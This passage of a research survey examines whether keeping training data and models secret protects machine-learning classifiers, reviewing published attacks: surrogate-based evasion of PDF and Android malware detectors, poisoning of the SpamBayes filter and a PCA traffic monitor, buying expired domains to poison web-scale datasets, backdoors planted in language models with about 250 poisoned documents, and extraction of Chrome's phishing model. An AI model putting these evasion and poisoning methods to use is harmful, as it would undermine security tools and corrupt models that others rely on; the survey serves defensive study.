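The second attacker has one weight wrong by a sixth and another by half, yet needs only 1 percent more change, because the surrogate's direction is about 8 degrees off and the cosine falls slowly at small angles. Even a direction 37 degrees off would keep 80 percent of the effect. The third attacker needs 67 percent more change.

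How much a missing feature hinders an attacker also depends on which changes are possible. The informed attacker in this example lowers the first feature. If attackers could only add things, as in the PDF experiments, that would be impossible, and all three attackers would do best to raise the second feature by 1.6. Hiding the first feature would then give no protection, but an attacker who didn't know the second would have no useful change to make. A defender who wants to hide a few features should therefore choose the ones that would help the attacker most, which aren't always the ones that matter most for detection.

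The cosine only compares the attacker with a better-informed one. The damage also depends on the length of the real gradient, because even a poorly aimed step can do harm if the real score changes steeply. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler models, mainly those trained with a heavier penalty on large weights, had smaller gradients and were harder to evade than more complex models from the same learning algorithm.

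Simpler models also made better surrogates for evasion. A complex model fits the peculiarities of its training sample, so its score has dips that depend on which files the attacker happened to collect. An attack can settle in one of these dips and fail against other models. To test this, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 images for the real classifiers and another 5,900 for the surrogates, with no queries. For every learning algorithm they tried, attacks built on the simpler version transferred better. Attacks built on surrogates trained with a fifth of the attacker's images caused about as many errors as those built on surrogates trained with all of them.

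The main findings also held for DREBIN, the detector of malicious Android apps. In that test, the attacker could add up to 30 of the 5,000 most informative features but could not remove any. An attacker apparently doesn't need a detector as good as the defender's, and a crude one trained on less data may even be more useful for planning the attack.

The type of model can matter a good deal, however. Maiorca and colleagues used a support vector machine (SVM) as a surrogate for a random forest and gave the attacker the forest's own training data, so the attacker lacked only the algorithm. After 100 changes per file, the SVMs they attacked directly missed all the malware, but the forest still caught 40 percent of it. Maiorca and colleagues don't conclude that forests are safer in general, because an attack designed for forests might do better. In the digit experiments, forests were easy to fool.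 One tree tested whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack got past it by raising the pixel from 0 to 0.028.

### A hundred PDF files

The best-known evidence that an attacker can do without the training data is the PDF experiment in the 2013 paper. Biggio and colleagues trained the real detector on a random half of their 1,000 files and drew the attacker's 100 files from the other half. They repeated this for five splits, with five surrogates for each. They set the detector's threshold to wrongly flag 0.5 percent of harmless files, and measured how many malicious files got through as the attacker added up to 50 keywords.

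An attacker who knew the linear SVM almost always evaded it with 5 to 10 added keywords. An attacker with a surrogate did only slightly worse.

The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack keeps adding one keyword, usually /Linearized, until its count reaches the cap of 100, and then moves on to the next. A surrogate therefore has to identify the few keywords that most strongly suggest a harmless file, but it doesn't have to get their weights right. A hundred files are probably enough to identify those keywords.

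Evading non-linear SVMs took more changes. Gradient masking made neural networks look much more robust at first. Their score was almost flat away from the boundary, so the search stopped after a few steps. The mimicry component gave the search a direction, and the networks then became much easier to evade, whether the attacker had full knowledge or only a surrogate. For linear SVMs, the mimicry component only hindered the search.

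Several conditions favoured the attacker:

- The surrogate files came from the same collection as the detector's training files.
- The attacker had the exact keyword list.
- The attacker knew the type of classifier.
- The real detector labelled the attacker's files.

True labels gave similar results, since the detector classified nearly all the files correctly. The shared source is a more serious concern, because a real attacker would get harmless files from one place and malware from another, and neither set would be a random sample of the defender's data.

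### Evading a detector in service

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov took away some of these advantages by attacking PDFrate while it was running as a public website. PDFrate's random forest has 1,000 trees, and its score is the percentage of them that vote "malicious". They wrote their own code to extract the features, using published descriptions of 135 of the 202 features and the information the website returned about test files. They call this time-consuming expert work, but a small hurdle for a motivated attacker.

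Šrndić and Laskov could change 68 of the features, though they could only increase 33 of those. PDFrate searched the raw bytes from beginning to end for patterns. An ordinary PDF reader starts from the end of the file, where the trailer gives the position of a table of the file's objects, and jumps straight to that table. So Šrndić and Laskov inserted extra text between the table and the trailer, where PDFrate counted it and PDF readers ignored it. A separate analysis service, Wepawet, confirmed that the malware still worked.

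The files built from the search's feature vectors did not match them exactly, because changing one feature can change others. Adding an author's name, for example, also changes the file's size and the relative position of everything in it. In one case the vector specified a file size of −426,760 bytes, and the real file was 26,782 bytes. Even so, the finished files were close enough to their target vectors.

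All four of Šrndić and Laskov's attackers knew the documented features. They differed in whether they had the training data and whether they knew the classifier was a random forest. PDFrate's designers had trained this version on 10,000 files from Contagio, a public collection, so Šrndić and Laskov could give some attackers an almost exact copy. The others got a surrogate set of the same size, made up of malware uploaded to the scanning service VirusTotal in March 2012 and harmless PDFs from Google searches. Attackers who didn't know the classifier type used an SVM.

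Šrndić and Laskov tried two attacks. In the first, the attacker makes 30 versions of a malicious file, each copying a different harmless file's values for every feature that can be changed, and submits the version that scores lowest on the attacker's own classifier. The second is the gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues with the mimicry component. This attack works only with the SVM because a random forest has no usable gradient.

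The attacks started from 100 malicious files that were in PDFrate's training data, which should have made the files harder to disguise. Almost all of them scored 100 percent before the attack. With the features alone, the gradient attack lowered the median score to about 33 percent. With the features, the training data and the classifier type, the copying attack lowered it to about 28 percent. Copying gained more from the extra knowledge, since its median with the features alone was 42 percent.

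PDFrate let its users choose the threshold. At 50 percent, at least three quarters of the files would have passed in every version of the attack except copying by an attacker who knew only the features. Users who kept false alarms below half a percent would also have seen detection drop sharply. An attacker who knew only the features lowered the median score by 67 points. Hiding the training data and the type of classifier would have kept it about 5 points higher than if the attacker had known those too.

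Šrndić and Laskov conclude that knowledge of the features contributes most to a successful attack, and they see no way to protect hand-picked features except to hide a critical mass of them. The claim about feature knowledge is plausible, but they didn't test it, because all their attackers knew the features. In proposing to hide features, they overlook attackers like those of Xu and colleagues, who can see scores and don't need a feature list. PDFrate was already hiding 67 features, a third of the total, and attackers still evaded it.

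A defender could add simulated attacks to the secret training data, as PDFrate's designers had suggested, so that the classifier would learn to recognise them. Šrndić and Laskov found that this worked well when the simulated attack was the same as the real one, but detection fell below 10 percent when the two differed.

### Learning from the target's answers

An attacker who can query the classifier needs to collect very little data. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online service that automatically trained a neural network on them. They never saw the network's design or parameters. As attackers, they could submit images and see which digit the network chose, but not a confidence score.

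For one version of the attack, they drew 100 digits themselves with a laptop trackpad. The network labelled the digits, and they trained a substitute on the result. They then made a new image from each old one by shifting every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that most affected the substitute's output for the assigned digit, and had the network label the new images too. This doubled the collection:

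Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ {x + λ · sign(J(x)) : x in Sₖ}

J(x) is the gradient of the substitute's output for the digit that the network assigned to x, and λ is the size of the shift. The new images lie where the substitute's answers are changing, so their labels help locate the boundaries between digits. Substitutes trained on random noise failed to learn.

After six rounds the attackers had 6,400 labelled images, and the substitute recognised only 67 percent of ordinary digits. But when they altered test images to fool the substitute, shifting pixels by 0.3, the MetaMind network misread 78.7 percent of them. When they started with 150 standard test images instead of the trackpad digits, it misread 84.2 percent. In similar attacks, models that Amazon and Google had trained misread 96.2 and 88.9 percent of the altered images, respectively.

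On a dataset of 43 kinds of traffic sign, attacks made with a substitute that was 60 percent accurate transferred at least as well as attacks made with two that were 71 percent accurate. Papernot and colleagues conclude that a substitute's accuracy is not strongly linked to how well its attacks transfer. They also found that the substitutes' gradients were correlated with the target's, as the cosine argument would lead us to expect.

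They also say the choice of network design matters little, but their numbers are less clear on this. In tests against a network of their own, with a pixel shift of 0.4, nine designs gave transfer rates from 43 to 76 percent, and the highest rate came from the design that matched the target's.

This attack needs none of the secret training data, but it takes thousands of queries. Some companies in the survey by Grosse and colleagues allowed fewer than 100. After the first 100 queries, the substitute that started from trackpad digits recognised only 19 percent of test images.

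### Stopping at the boundary or going past it

In most of these experiments, attackers did well without the training data. But they did badly in the FAIL experiments on handwritten digits, where even attackers with 70 percent of the training images fooled the real network only 18 percent of the time. One possible reason is that JSMA, the attack used in those experiments, usually stops as soon as it has fooled the surrogate.

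The three-weight detector shows why stopping at the surrogate's boundary is risky. Suppose the surrogate with weights (2.5, −2, 0.5) gives the malicious file a score of 2.5, while the real detector gives it 3.2. An attacker who stops when the surrogate's score reaches zero has made a change of 0.77, but the real score is still 0.34, so the detector catches the file. With a change of 0.9, the real score is −0.13, and the file passes. The direction was almost perfect both times, but the first change was too small because the two boundaries are in slightly different places. Since the attacker can't see the real boundary, it makes sense to go well past the surrogate's.

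Demontis and colleagues say it is widely acknowledged that attacks which fool the surrogate with high confidence transfer better than those which make the smallest possible change. They used only high-confidence attacks, so their experiments don't measure the difference. PDFrate offers some indirect evidence. The gradient attack pushed every file far onto the harmless side of the SVM. PDFrate's scores moved much less, but far enough for most files to pass at a 50 percent threshold.

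Papernot and colleagues give more direct figures from tests against their own network. Shifting pixels by 0.25 made it misread 22 percent of images, and shifting them by 0.5 made it misread 85 percent. Some of that increase would probably have occurred without a surrogate, because any large change makes an image harder to read.

The same paper also compared JSMA with the simpler method that shifts every pixel at once, and found that the two transferred about equally well when they changed the image by similar amounts. JSMA's choice of pixels therefore doesn't seem to be the problem, so its early stop is a likely cause of the FAIL results.

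In those results, the attackers who couldn't see about a third of the pixels did even worse against the real network than those who lacked 30 percent of the training images, although they changed their images roughly twice as much on average. This is a possible objection, but the two groups also had different surrogates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of change.

The way the attackers assembled their training sets can't be the whole explanation, though Suciu and colleagues blame it. Demontis and colleagues also trained their surrogates on ordinary random samples, without queries, and the resulting attacks transferred well.

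A third difference is that JSMA aims for one particular wrong digit. If Suciu and colleagues counted only that digit as a success, their attackers had a harder task than attackers for whom any error would do. When the only classes are 8 and 9, any error produces the intended digit.

The early stop therefore probably explains part of the result, but these experiments don't show how much. A direct test would use the same surrogates and let the attack continue past the boundary. Until someone runs that test, the 18 percent is not a reliable measure of how much secret training data contribute to security. The attacker decides when to stop, and in malware detection often has little reason to stop early, because people don't notice how many times /Linearized occurs in a PDF, whereas they would notice a badly distorted photograph.

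### Data from another source or an earlier time

The surrogate data in the PDFrate study differed from the defender's. The SVM trained on the surrogate set was 99.5 percent accurate on files from that set, but only 61 percent accurate on PDFrate's training data. It classified more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files as harmless before they were modified. Yet the attack that relied on this SVM lowered PDFrate's median score to about 33 percent.

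A likely reason is that PDFrate's own training data were good. An SVM trained on them was 98.5 percent accurate on the attacker's files, so it classified nearly all of the attacker's harmless PDFs correctly. It would probably also classify a malicious file made to resemble those PDFs as harmless. A useful detector has to recognise new harmless files from any source, so an attacker can imitate almost any collection of them.

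The mismatch did make it harder for the attacker to predict the result. When the attacker tested the copying attack on a random forest trained on the surrogate set, the median score was about 18 percent, but PDFrate gave the same files 37 percent. When the attacker's forest was trained on PDFrate's real training data, it gave 29 percent and PDFrate gave 28. Suciu and colleagues found a similar gap between perceived and actual success. A spammer who sends a million messages can ignore this gap, but it matters to someone who gets one attempt at a well-guarded network and will raise the alarm by failing.

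Time can make the mismatch worse. When Maiorca and colleagues trained ordinary Flash detectors only on malware from before 2016, the detectors caught 66 to 78 percent of the malware that appeared in 2016. A surrogate built from an old collection would presumably have similar gaps. Šrndić and Laskov attacked a version of PDFrate that was never retrained, partly because regular updates would have made their results hard to compare. Their attackers therefore didn't have to keep up with a changing target.

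In fraud detection, even the harmless examples are hard to get. A fraudster who has taken over a customer's account wants to make payments that look normal for that customer, but payment records are private. In *FRAUDability*, Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues (2023) assume that the attacker first breaks into some accounts, for example with malware that steals banking passwords, then records their transactions and trains a surrogate on them. In tests on data from a real shopping platform, 92 to 98 percent of the fraudulent transactions designed this way went undetected. The surrogate and the real detector had the same design, which helped the attacker.

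Doytshman and colleagues also describe earlier work on bank fraud by Carminati and colleagues, in which an attacker with only a set of old transactions evaded the detector 60 to 100 percent of the time. The attacker doesn't need recent records, but someone still has to steal them, so a bank makes the attack harder to begin by keeping payment data private. The maker of a PDF scanner gains much less from keeping its files secret, because attackers can download thousands of harmless PDFs.

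## Does secret training data protect against poisoning?

Secret training data might protect better against poisoning than against evasion. An evader attacks a classifier that is already trained, so a rough copy of it is often good enough to plan the attack. A poisoner has to change the classifier by adding examples to a training set that may be secret, and sees the result only after the defender retrains.

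A defender can hide any of three things about training data: the examples collected so far, the sources that will supply new ones (such as mailboxes, websites or sensors), and the filtering rules that decide which collected examples go into training. An attacker needs to know the sources to plant a poisoned example, and the existing examples to predict what it would do.

### Planning the attack on surrogate data

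A poisoner who plans carefully has to solve one optimisation problem inside another. The attacker looks for the poisoned example (x_c, y_c) that maximises

L(V̂, ŵ), where ŵ is the result of training on D̂ ∪ {(x_c, y_c)}

D̂ is a surrogate training set, V̂ is a second sample on which the attacker measures the damage, and L is the loss. Each time the attacker adjusts x_c, they must retrain the surrogate model or estimate how its parameters would shift. The attacker then plants x_c in the real training data and hopes that the real model's parameters shift in the same way. An attacker who has the real data avoids this uncertainty, and *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* treats that attacker as the worst case.

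Some mistakes in the surrogate harm the attack much more than others. In an example with invented numbers, a detector scores each file and sets its threshold midway between the average harmless score and the average malicious score. The defender's 100 harmless files average 2 and the malicious files average 8, so the threshold is 5. To get a malicious file with a score of 6 past the detector, the attacker must raise the harmless average above 4. The attacker can do this by planting 34 files that score 10 and that the defender labels harmless.

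If the attacker's own harmless files averaged 2.2, the attacker would plant only 31 files and just miss the target, but a few extra files would make up for that error. If the defender has 1,000 harmless files instead of 100, the 34 planted files raise the threshold only to 5.13, and the attacker needs 334. Hiding the size of the training set therefore protects this detector more than hiding its exact contents.

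Real attacks also become less effective when the attacker lacks the training data. Suciu and colleagues' poisoning attack on DREBIN worked less often when the attacker had only similar apps, but it remained usable.

### Poisoning a spam filter without seeing its mail

Some classifiers are simple enough that the poisoner doesn't need a surrogate. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word w a raw spam score:

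P(w) = r_S(w) / (r_S(w) + r_H(w))

Here r_S(w) is the fraction of the spam emails in the training set that contain w, and r_H(w) is the same fraction for legitimate emails. Because a word that has appeared only once or twice is weak evidence, the filter then pulls the score towards a default value x:

f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P(w)) / (s + N(w))

N(w) is the number of training emails that contain w, and s sets the strength of the pull. The filter combines the scores of up to 150 of a message's most informative words, then labels the message spam, legitimate or unsure.

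The attacker sends emails full of words that legitimate mail is likely to contain. The defender correctly labels these emails as spam and trains on them, which raises the spam score of every word in them. Legitimate mail then starts to look like spam, and the attacker doesn't have to trick anyone into mislabeling an email.

The table shows the effect of 101 such emails on three words, with s = 1, x = 0.5 and an invented training set of 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam emails.

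| Word | Legitimate emails with the word | Spam emails with the word | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 2,000 | 500 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Rare | 2 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| New to the filter | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The common word's score hardly moves because the filter has plenty of evidence about that word. The scores of the rarer words move almost all the way. Huang and colleagues point out that most words are rare, so the next email will probably contain several rare words, even though it probably won't contain any particular one.

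An attacker who could see the training data would know which words are rare, but the attack doesn't require this knowledge. SpamBayes scores each word separately, so adding one word to the attack email doesn't change the score of any other, and the attacker can include them all. Nelson and colleagues show that this is the best strategy for someone who knows nothing about the victim's mail. Poisoning is supposed to be difficult because the attacker must predict how new examples will combine with unseen ones, but there is little need to do so here.

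They compared three word lists on a training set of 10,000 emails, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the Enron company's mail:

- A standard English dictionary of 98,568 words, for an attacker who knows only the victim's language.
- The 90,000 most frequent words in postings to Usenet, an old network of public discussion groups, which include slang and common misspellings.
- Every word that could occur, which no real attacker could list but the experiment could simulate.

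With 101 attack emails, about 1 percent of the training set, the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail. The English dictionary did less damage because it lacked slang and misspellings, while the ideal list soon made the filter label all legitimate mail as spam. But Nelson and colleagues judged that with 1 percent of the training set poisoned, any of the three attacks would make the filter useless to most users. Knowing how people write still helped the attacker, who could learn it well enough from public newsgroups.

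An attacker who doesn't know the victim's mail has to send very long emails. At 204 attack emails, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. That is 90,000 words per attack email, compared with fewer than 300 in an ordinary email in the collection. An attacker who knew the victim's vocabulary better could send much shorter emails, so keeping the mail secret at least makes the attack easier to notice.

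Nelson and colleagues also tested a *focused* attack, which tries to block one specific future email. In their example, a company bidding for a contract wants the customer's filter to catch a competitor's bid, so it sends the customer spam that mentions the competitor's name, products and staff. They modelled the attacker's knowledge as the probability of guessing each word of the target email, and used a training set of 5,000 emails. When the attacker had a 50 percent chance of guessing each word, 100 attack emails made the filter misclassify the target 32 percent of the time. With 300 attack emails, guessing 30 percent of the words was enough to change the label of 60 percent of the targets.

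A half-right guess works because the score of a word in the attack rises steeply, while the score of a word the attacker missed falls only slightly as the total number of spam emails grows. The attacker needs to guess the wording of an email that hasn't arrived yet. Old mail might help, especially if bids follow a template, but a competitor may know the template anyway.

### Poisoning a traffic monitor

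The value of partial knowledge is clearer in an experiment on network traffic. The detector watched for sudden floods of traffic on Abilene, a US backbone network, by measuring the volume on 54 links every five minutes. It used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that accounted for most of the variation in these measurements, and it raised an alarm when traffic departed too far from those patterns.

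The attacker controls one entry point to the network and plans to flood a target next week. This week, the attacker sends meaningless extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route. This makes traffic on that route vary more, so the retrained detector treats large swings there as normal and may miss the flood.

Huang and colleagues describe three attackers. The uninformed attacker adds chaff at random. The locally informed attacker can see the traffic at the compromised entry point, and the globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. No real attacker could know that much, but Huang and colleagues included this case to find the limits of the attack.

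The locally informed attacker added chaff that increased average traffic on the affected links by 10 percent, and this raised the share of floods that the detector missed from 3.67 to 28 percent. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) reported a similar rise, from 4 to 24 percent, in an early account of the work, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*. They also found that chaff guided by local traffic worked better than random chaff.

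The formula for the variance of a sum suggests why. If y is the ordinary traffic and c is the chaff, then

Var(y + c) = Var(y) + Var(c) + 2 Cov(y, c)

Random chaff is unrelated to the ordinary traffic, so the last term is about zero. The locally informed attacker adds the most chaff when traffic is above average, which makes the last term positive and produces more variation with the same amount of chaff.

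So secrecy about traffic handicaps the attacker in this case. But the most useful part is hard to hide from the most likely attackers, because someone who can inject traffic at an entry point can often watch the traffic there too. A network operator can more realistically hide traffic in the rest of the network, which leaves the attacker locally rather than globally informed.

### Attacks through known sources

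For models trained on the open web, much of the content is already public, and the attacker's main problem is getting poisoned examples into the collection. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker with little money and no inside knowledge can do this using a public list of sources.

LAION-400M is a list of about 400 million web addresses of images, each with a caption. Storage costs, privacy and copyright all discourage distributing the images themselves, so its maintainers distribute only the list, and each user downloads the images from the web. Over time, some of the websites close and their domain names expire. Anyone who buys an expired domain can put a different image at the listed address, and everyone who downloads the collection afterwards will get the new image with the old caption.

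The researchers looked up the domains in ten such collections and ranked the expired ones by the number of images per dollar. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of the images in each collection. The researchers bought a few domains to count visitors, without serving any images, and estimated that they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack.

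They also simulated the attack on their own model, using only images whose domains could be bought for a total of $1,000. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of LAION-400M, made the model misclassify a chosen picture in the intended way 60 percent of the time. They couldn't change the captions, so they picked images whose captions already suited the attack. An attacker could therefore use the public list to learn which domains to buy as well as where the defender would look.

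Hiding the list would have stopped this attack, or at least forced the attacker to guess which expired domains a downloader would visit. But a collection meant for general use can't have a secret list. Carlini and colleagues instead recommended also publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the image changes. A downloader can then discard any image that doesn't match its hash. This blocks the attack but also discards harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in an older collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals, mostly because websites routinely resize or re-encode their images.

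A company that assembles its own training data can keep its list of sources private, except for what the law requires it to disclose. The summaries required by the EU name the domains that supplied the most material. These domains are unlikely to expire unnoticed, but an attacker may be able to post on them.

Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a bad edit that is live when its article is copied stays in the snapshot even after editors undo it. The English Wikipedia took its snapshots on known dates and copied articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would copy a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. They estimated that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5 percent of articles, though this ignores obstacles such as limits on how fast one person can edit.

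Everyone knows that developers use Wikipedia, so the source can't be secret, but the time at which each article is copied can be. Carlini and colleagues calculated that copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5 percent of them from a single malicious edit. Using a new random order for each snapshot also meets both conditions for a legitimate secret that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues set out in 2019, because the order is easy to replace and can't be predicted from past ones. An attacker can still defeat this protection by repeatedly restoring the edit. A more thorough remedy, which needs no secret, would be for Wikipedia to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime.

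### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

In the invented detector with one score per file, a larger training set diluted the poison, so an attacker had to know the set's size. Many researchers made a similar assumption about large language models and measured poison as a percentage of the training data. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They found that the success of the attack they studied depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the percentage.

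The attack was a *backdoor*, which makes a model behave normally unless its input contains a trigger phrase. In the main experiment, the trigger made the model produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave the larger models proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

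The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. In earlier work, researchers had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1 percent, or about 155,000 documents of the same length for this model.

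The pattern held for a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. It also held when Souly and colleagues further trained existing models on smaller datasets. Increasing the clean data in those datasets from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

They note that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. The SpamBayes formula suggests another reason. If no clean email contains the word w, then r_H(w) is zero, and P(w) is 1 after a single attack email, however large the training set. A language model works very differently, but a trigger that never occurs in ordinary text may have a similar advantage, because no clean document pairs it with normal behavior.

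Keeping the contents of the training data secret therefore seems to give little protection against this kind of backdoor. The attacker doesn't need to know what else is in the data or how much of it there is, and can easily invent a phrase that nobody else uses. However, Souly and colleagues only tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, and didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns such a model into a product. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

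The percentage of training data that is corrupt still matters to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much worse a language model gets at predicting clean text when a fraction ε of its training tokens is corrupt. The relative loss of quality grows roughly as a power of ε, and the relationship changes as training goes on. A fixed number of corrupt documents does less of this damage to a model trained on a larger set, and an attacker who doesn't know the set's size can't predict the damage, so keeping the size secret is useful against this attack.

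If 250 documents are enough, the attacker still has to get them into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies an attacker who posts the poison as comments on ordinary web pages. It estimates that such a comment has a 0.13 percent chance of reaching the final training data. At that rate, the attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. The paper allows for lower odds and gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which it considers within reach of automated commenting.

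This attacker doesn't need a developer's source list. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97 percent of the available documents in Dolma 3, an open collection of training text, and all of those in two other collections, DCLM and FineWeb. A developer that starts from Common Crawl but keeps its source list secret hides very little from an attacker who can post comments on a large part of the web.

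### Hiding the filtering rules

An attacker who knows how the defender filters new examples can add the filter to the optimisation problem and search only among examples that will pass. Hiding the filtering rules makes this harder, and the attacker gets little feedback about them. A spammer can often see whether an email arrived, but not whether the defender later left it out of the training set. Filtering rules are also easier to replace than training data. In theory, they are therefore a better secret than the data's contents or sources.

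Nelson and colleagues proposed a method for screening SpamBayes's training emails called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It trains a small filter on 20 emails, with and without the email being tested, and compares the two versions on 50 others. It repeats this with five random samples and rejects the email if it does too much harm on average. In a preliminary test, each dictionary attack email reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between those figures caught every attack email without rejecting any ordinary spam.

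RONI worked here without being secret, but the attackers weren't trying to get past it. An attacker who knew the cut-off could split the dictionary across many shorter emails, each of which would do less harm. Nelson and colleagues didn't test this, so their result doesn't show how much protection a secret cut-off would add.

The traffic experiment suggests that an attacker can make up for not knowing a cut-off by being patient. Each week, the defender removed everything the detector had flagged and then retrained it. In a Boiling Frog attack, the attacker starts with very little chaff and adds more every week, so each retrained detector lets through slightly more than the last. Rubinstein and colleagues report a 50 percent chance of evasion after three weeks of increasing the traffic by 5 percent a week. A more cautious attacker can increase it more slowly but must wait longer.

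Secret filtering rules help least against poison that looks like ordinary data. The study of web comments found signs that the planted text didn't affect the quality scores that developers use to filter web pages. RONI failed completely against the focused attack on SpamBayes, because the attack emails change how SpamBayes classifies a message that hasn't arrived yet, and RONI can only measure their effect on messages it already has.

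## Do secret models and training data stay secret?

Most of the attackers described so far managed without a classifier's hidden parts, either by building a substitute or by choosing an attack that didn't need them. But attackers can sometimes get the hidden parts. To let people use a model, its owner has to install it on their computers or answer their queries, and attackers can exploit either kind of access.

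### Models inside products

In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), Liang, Su and colleagues reverse-engineered the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser, which had more than a billion users. Chrome first compared each web address with lists of known bad sites. If it found no match, the filter ran on the user's own computer and gave the page a score between 0 and 1. Chrome asked Google's servers to check the address only if the score was 0.5 or above, and it did so before blocking the page.

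The filter was a logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its sum into a probability:

L = W₁ + Σ Wᵢ · (product of the feature values in rule i)

score = e^L / (1 + e^L)

It had 2,130 scoring rules. The first was a constant, and each of the others combined one to four features, such as part of the web address or a phrase of one to five words on the page. Most features were either present or absent, so a rule usually counted only if the page had all its features.

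Google had trained the filter on its own computers, and the training pages never left them, but the weights had to be in the browser. Liang and colleagues ran the browser in a debugger, paused it at the scoring function and read the weights from memory. The features took more work to recover because Google had stored each one as a hash, or short fingerprint.

Nobody knows how to work backwards from a hash made with SHA-256, the function Google used, but anyone can hash a guess and see whether the result matches. Hashing therefore protects a long random text, which nobody will guess, but it doesn't protect an item from a list short enough to try in full. Liang and colleagues tried several such lists:

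| What they hashed | Time | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 top-level domain names | 5 minutes | 69 |
| Addresses of 30,000 past phishing pages | 4 minutes | 171 |
| A database of 2 million web addresses | 20 minutes | 403 |
| Phrases from texts in seven languages | 8.8 hours | 292 |
| Words made from every combination of up to eight letters | 16 hours | 281 |

Many of these overlap. Including 14 features read directly from the code, they recovered 815 of the 1,009 features (80.8 percent). That fully exposed 1,807 of the rules (84.8 percent) and left only 127 completely hidden.

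Longer phrases wouldn't have helped much. A phrase is useful to the filter only if it occurs on real pages, so an attacker who collects real pages will find many of the phrases. The attacker couldn't hash all 10²⁰ five-word sequences that 10,000 common words can form, but could hash the ones in the collected pages, since a text of a million words contains fewer than a million different sequences. Google couldn't have mixed a secret value into the hashes either, because the browser would have needed that value to hash the words on each page.

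Liang and colleagues then edited 100 recent phishing pages. Adding features with negative weights brought every page's score below 0.5. When they added only structural features, such as links, pages needed 2.2 on average and at most six. Removing features with positive weights also worked on all 100 pages. Inserting six phrases into an imitation of Chase Bank's login page lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784, and Chrome displayed the page without a warning.

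Chrome regularly downloaded a new version of the model, so Google could replace the weights easily, as it should be possible to do with a key. But every attacker with Chrome got the new version too. Liang and colleagues conclude that closed source code and code obfuscation only make an attack harder, since an attacker who controls the computer can always watch the program run.

Examining the real product can also reveal things that a surrogate wouldn't. In 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber took apart Cylance's antivirus product, which used a learned model to score files on the customer's computer. They found that a separate mechanism could override the model's score for files resembling certain trusted programs, including a video game. Adding text from the game's program file got most of their malware samples past the model. Cylance denied that this was a universal bypass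 and changed the product. An attacker who had only trained a surrogate on similar files would have had no reason to expect this exception.

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with known images of child abuse, using a neural network called NeuralHash that reduces each photo to a short fingerprint. Within weeks, before Apple had put the network to use, a developer found it in an existing version of Apple's software and published instructions for extracting it. Other people soon made unrelated images with matching fingerprints. Apple replied that this wasn't the final version, and that its servers would check any matches with a second, undisclosed algorithm. That algorithm was much easier to keep secret because it would never run on a customer's phone. Apple later dropped the plan.

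### Recovering simple models from their answers

A model on a server is out of a debugger's reach, but its answers depend on its parameters. Lowd and Meek showed in 2005 how an attacker can recover a linear classifier from its verdicts alone. Given one object that the classifier blocks and one that it passes, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Starting from the blocked object, change one feature at a time to match the other object until the verdict flips. The last feature changed must have a weight other than zero.
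2. Adjust that feature by smaller and smaller amounts until the object lies almost exactly on the boundary.
3. Move the same feature one unit in the harmless direction. The object's score is now below the threshold by the size of that feature's weight.
4. Change each of the other features in turn, with the rest held still, until the verdict flips back.

Suppose the hidden weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, and the attacker has used the first feature for steps 1 to 3. The object is now 2 points below the threshold. The verdict flips if the second feature alone falls by 2 or the third alone rises by 4, so the attacker can infer that their weights are −1/2 and 1/4 times the first weight. The attacker never learns the absolute sizes but doesn't need them, because multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number leaves every verdict unchanged.

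This method requires the attacker to know the features and be able to set each one to any value. It fails on a spam filter that records only whether each word occurs, because those features can't be adjusted gradually. Lowd and Meek proved that for such a filter, even finding out whether a particular word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

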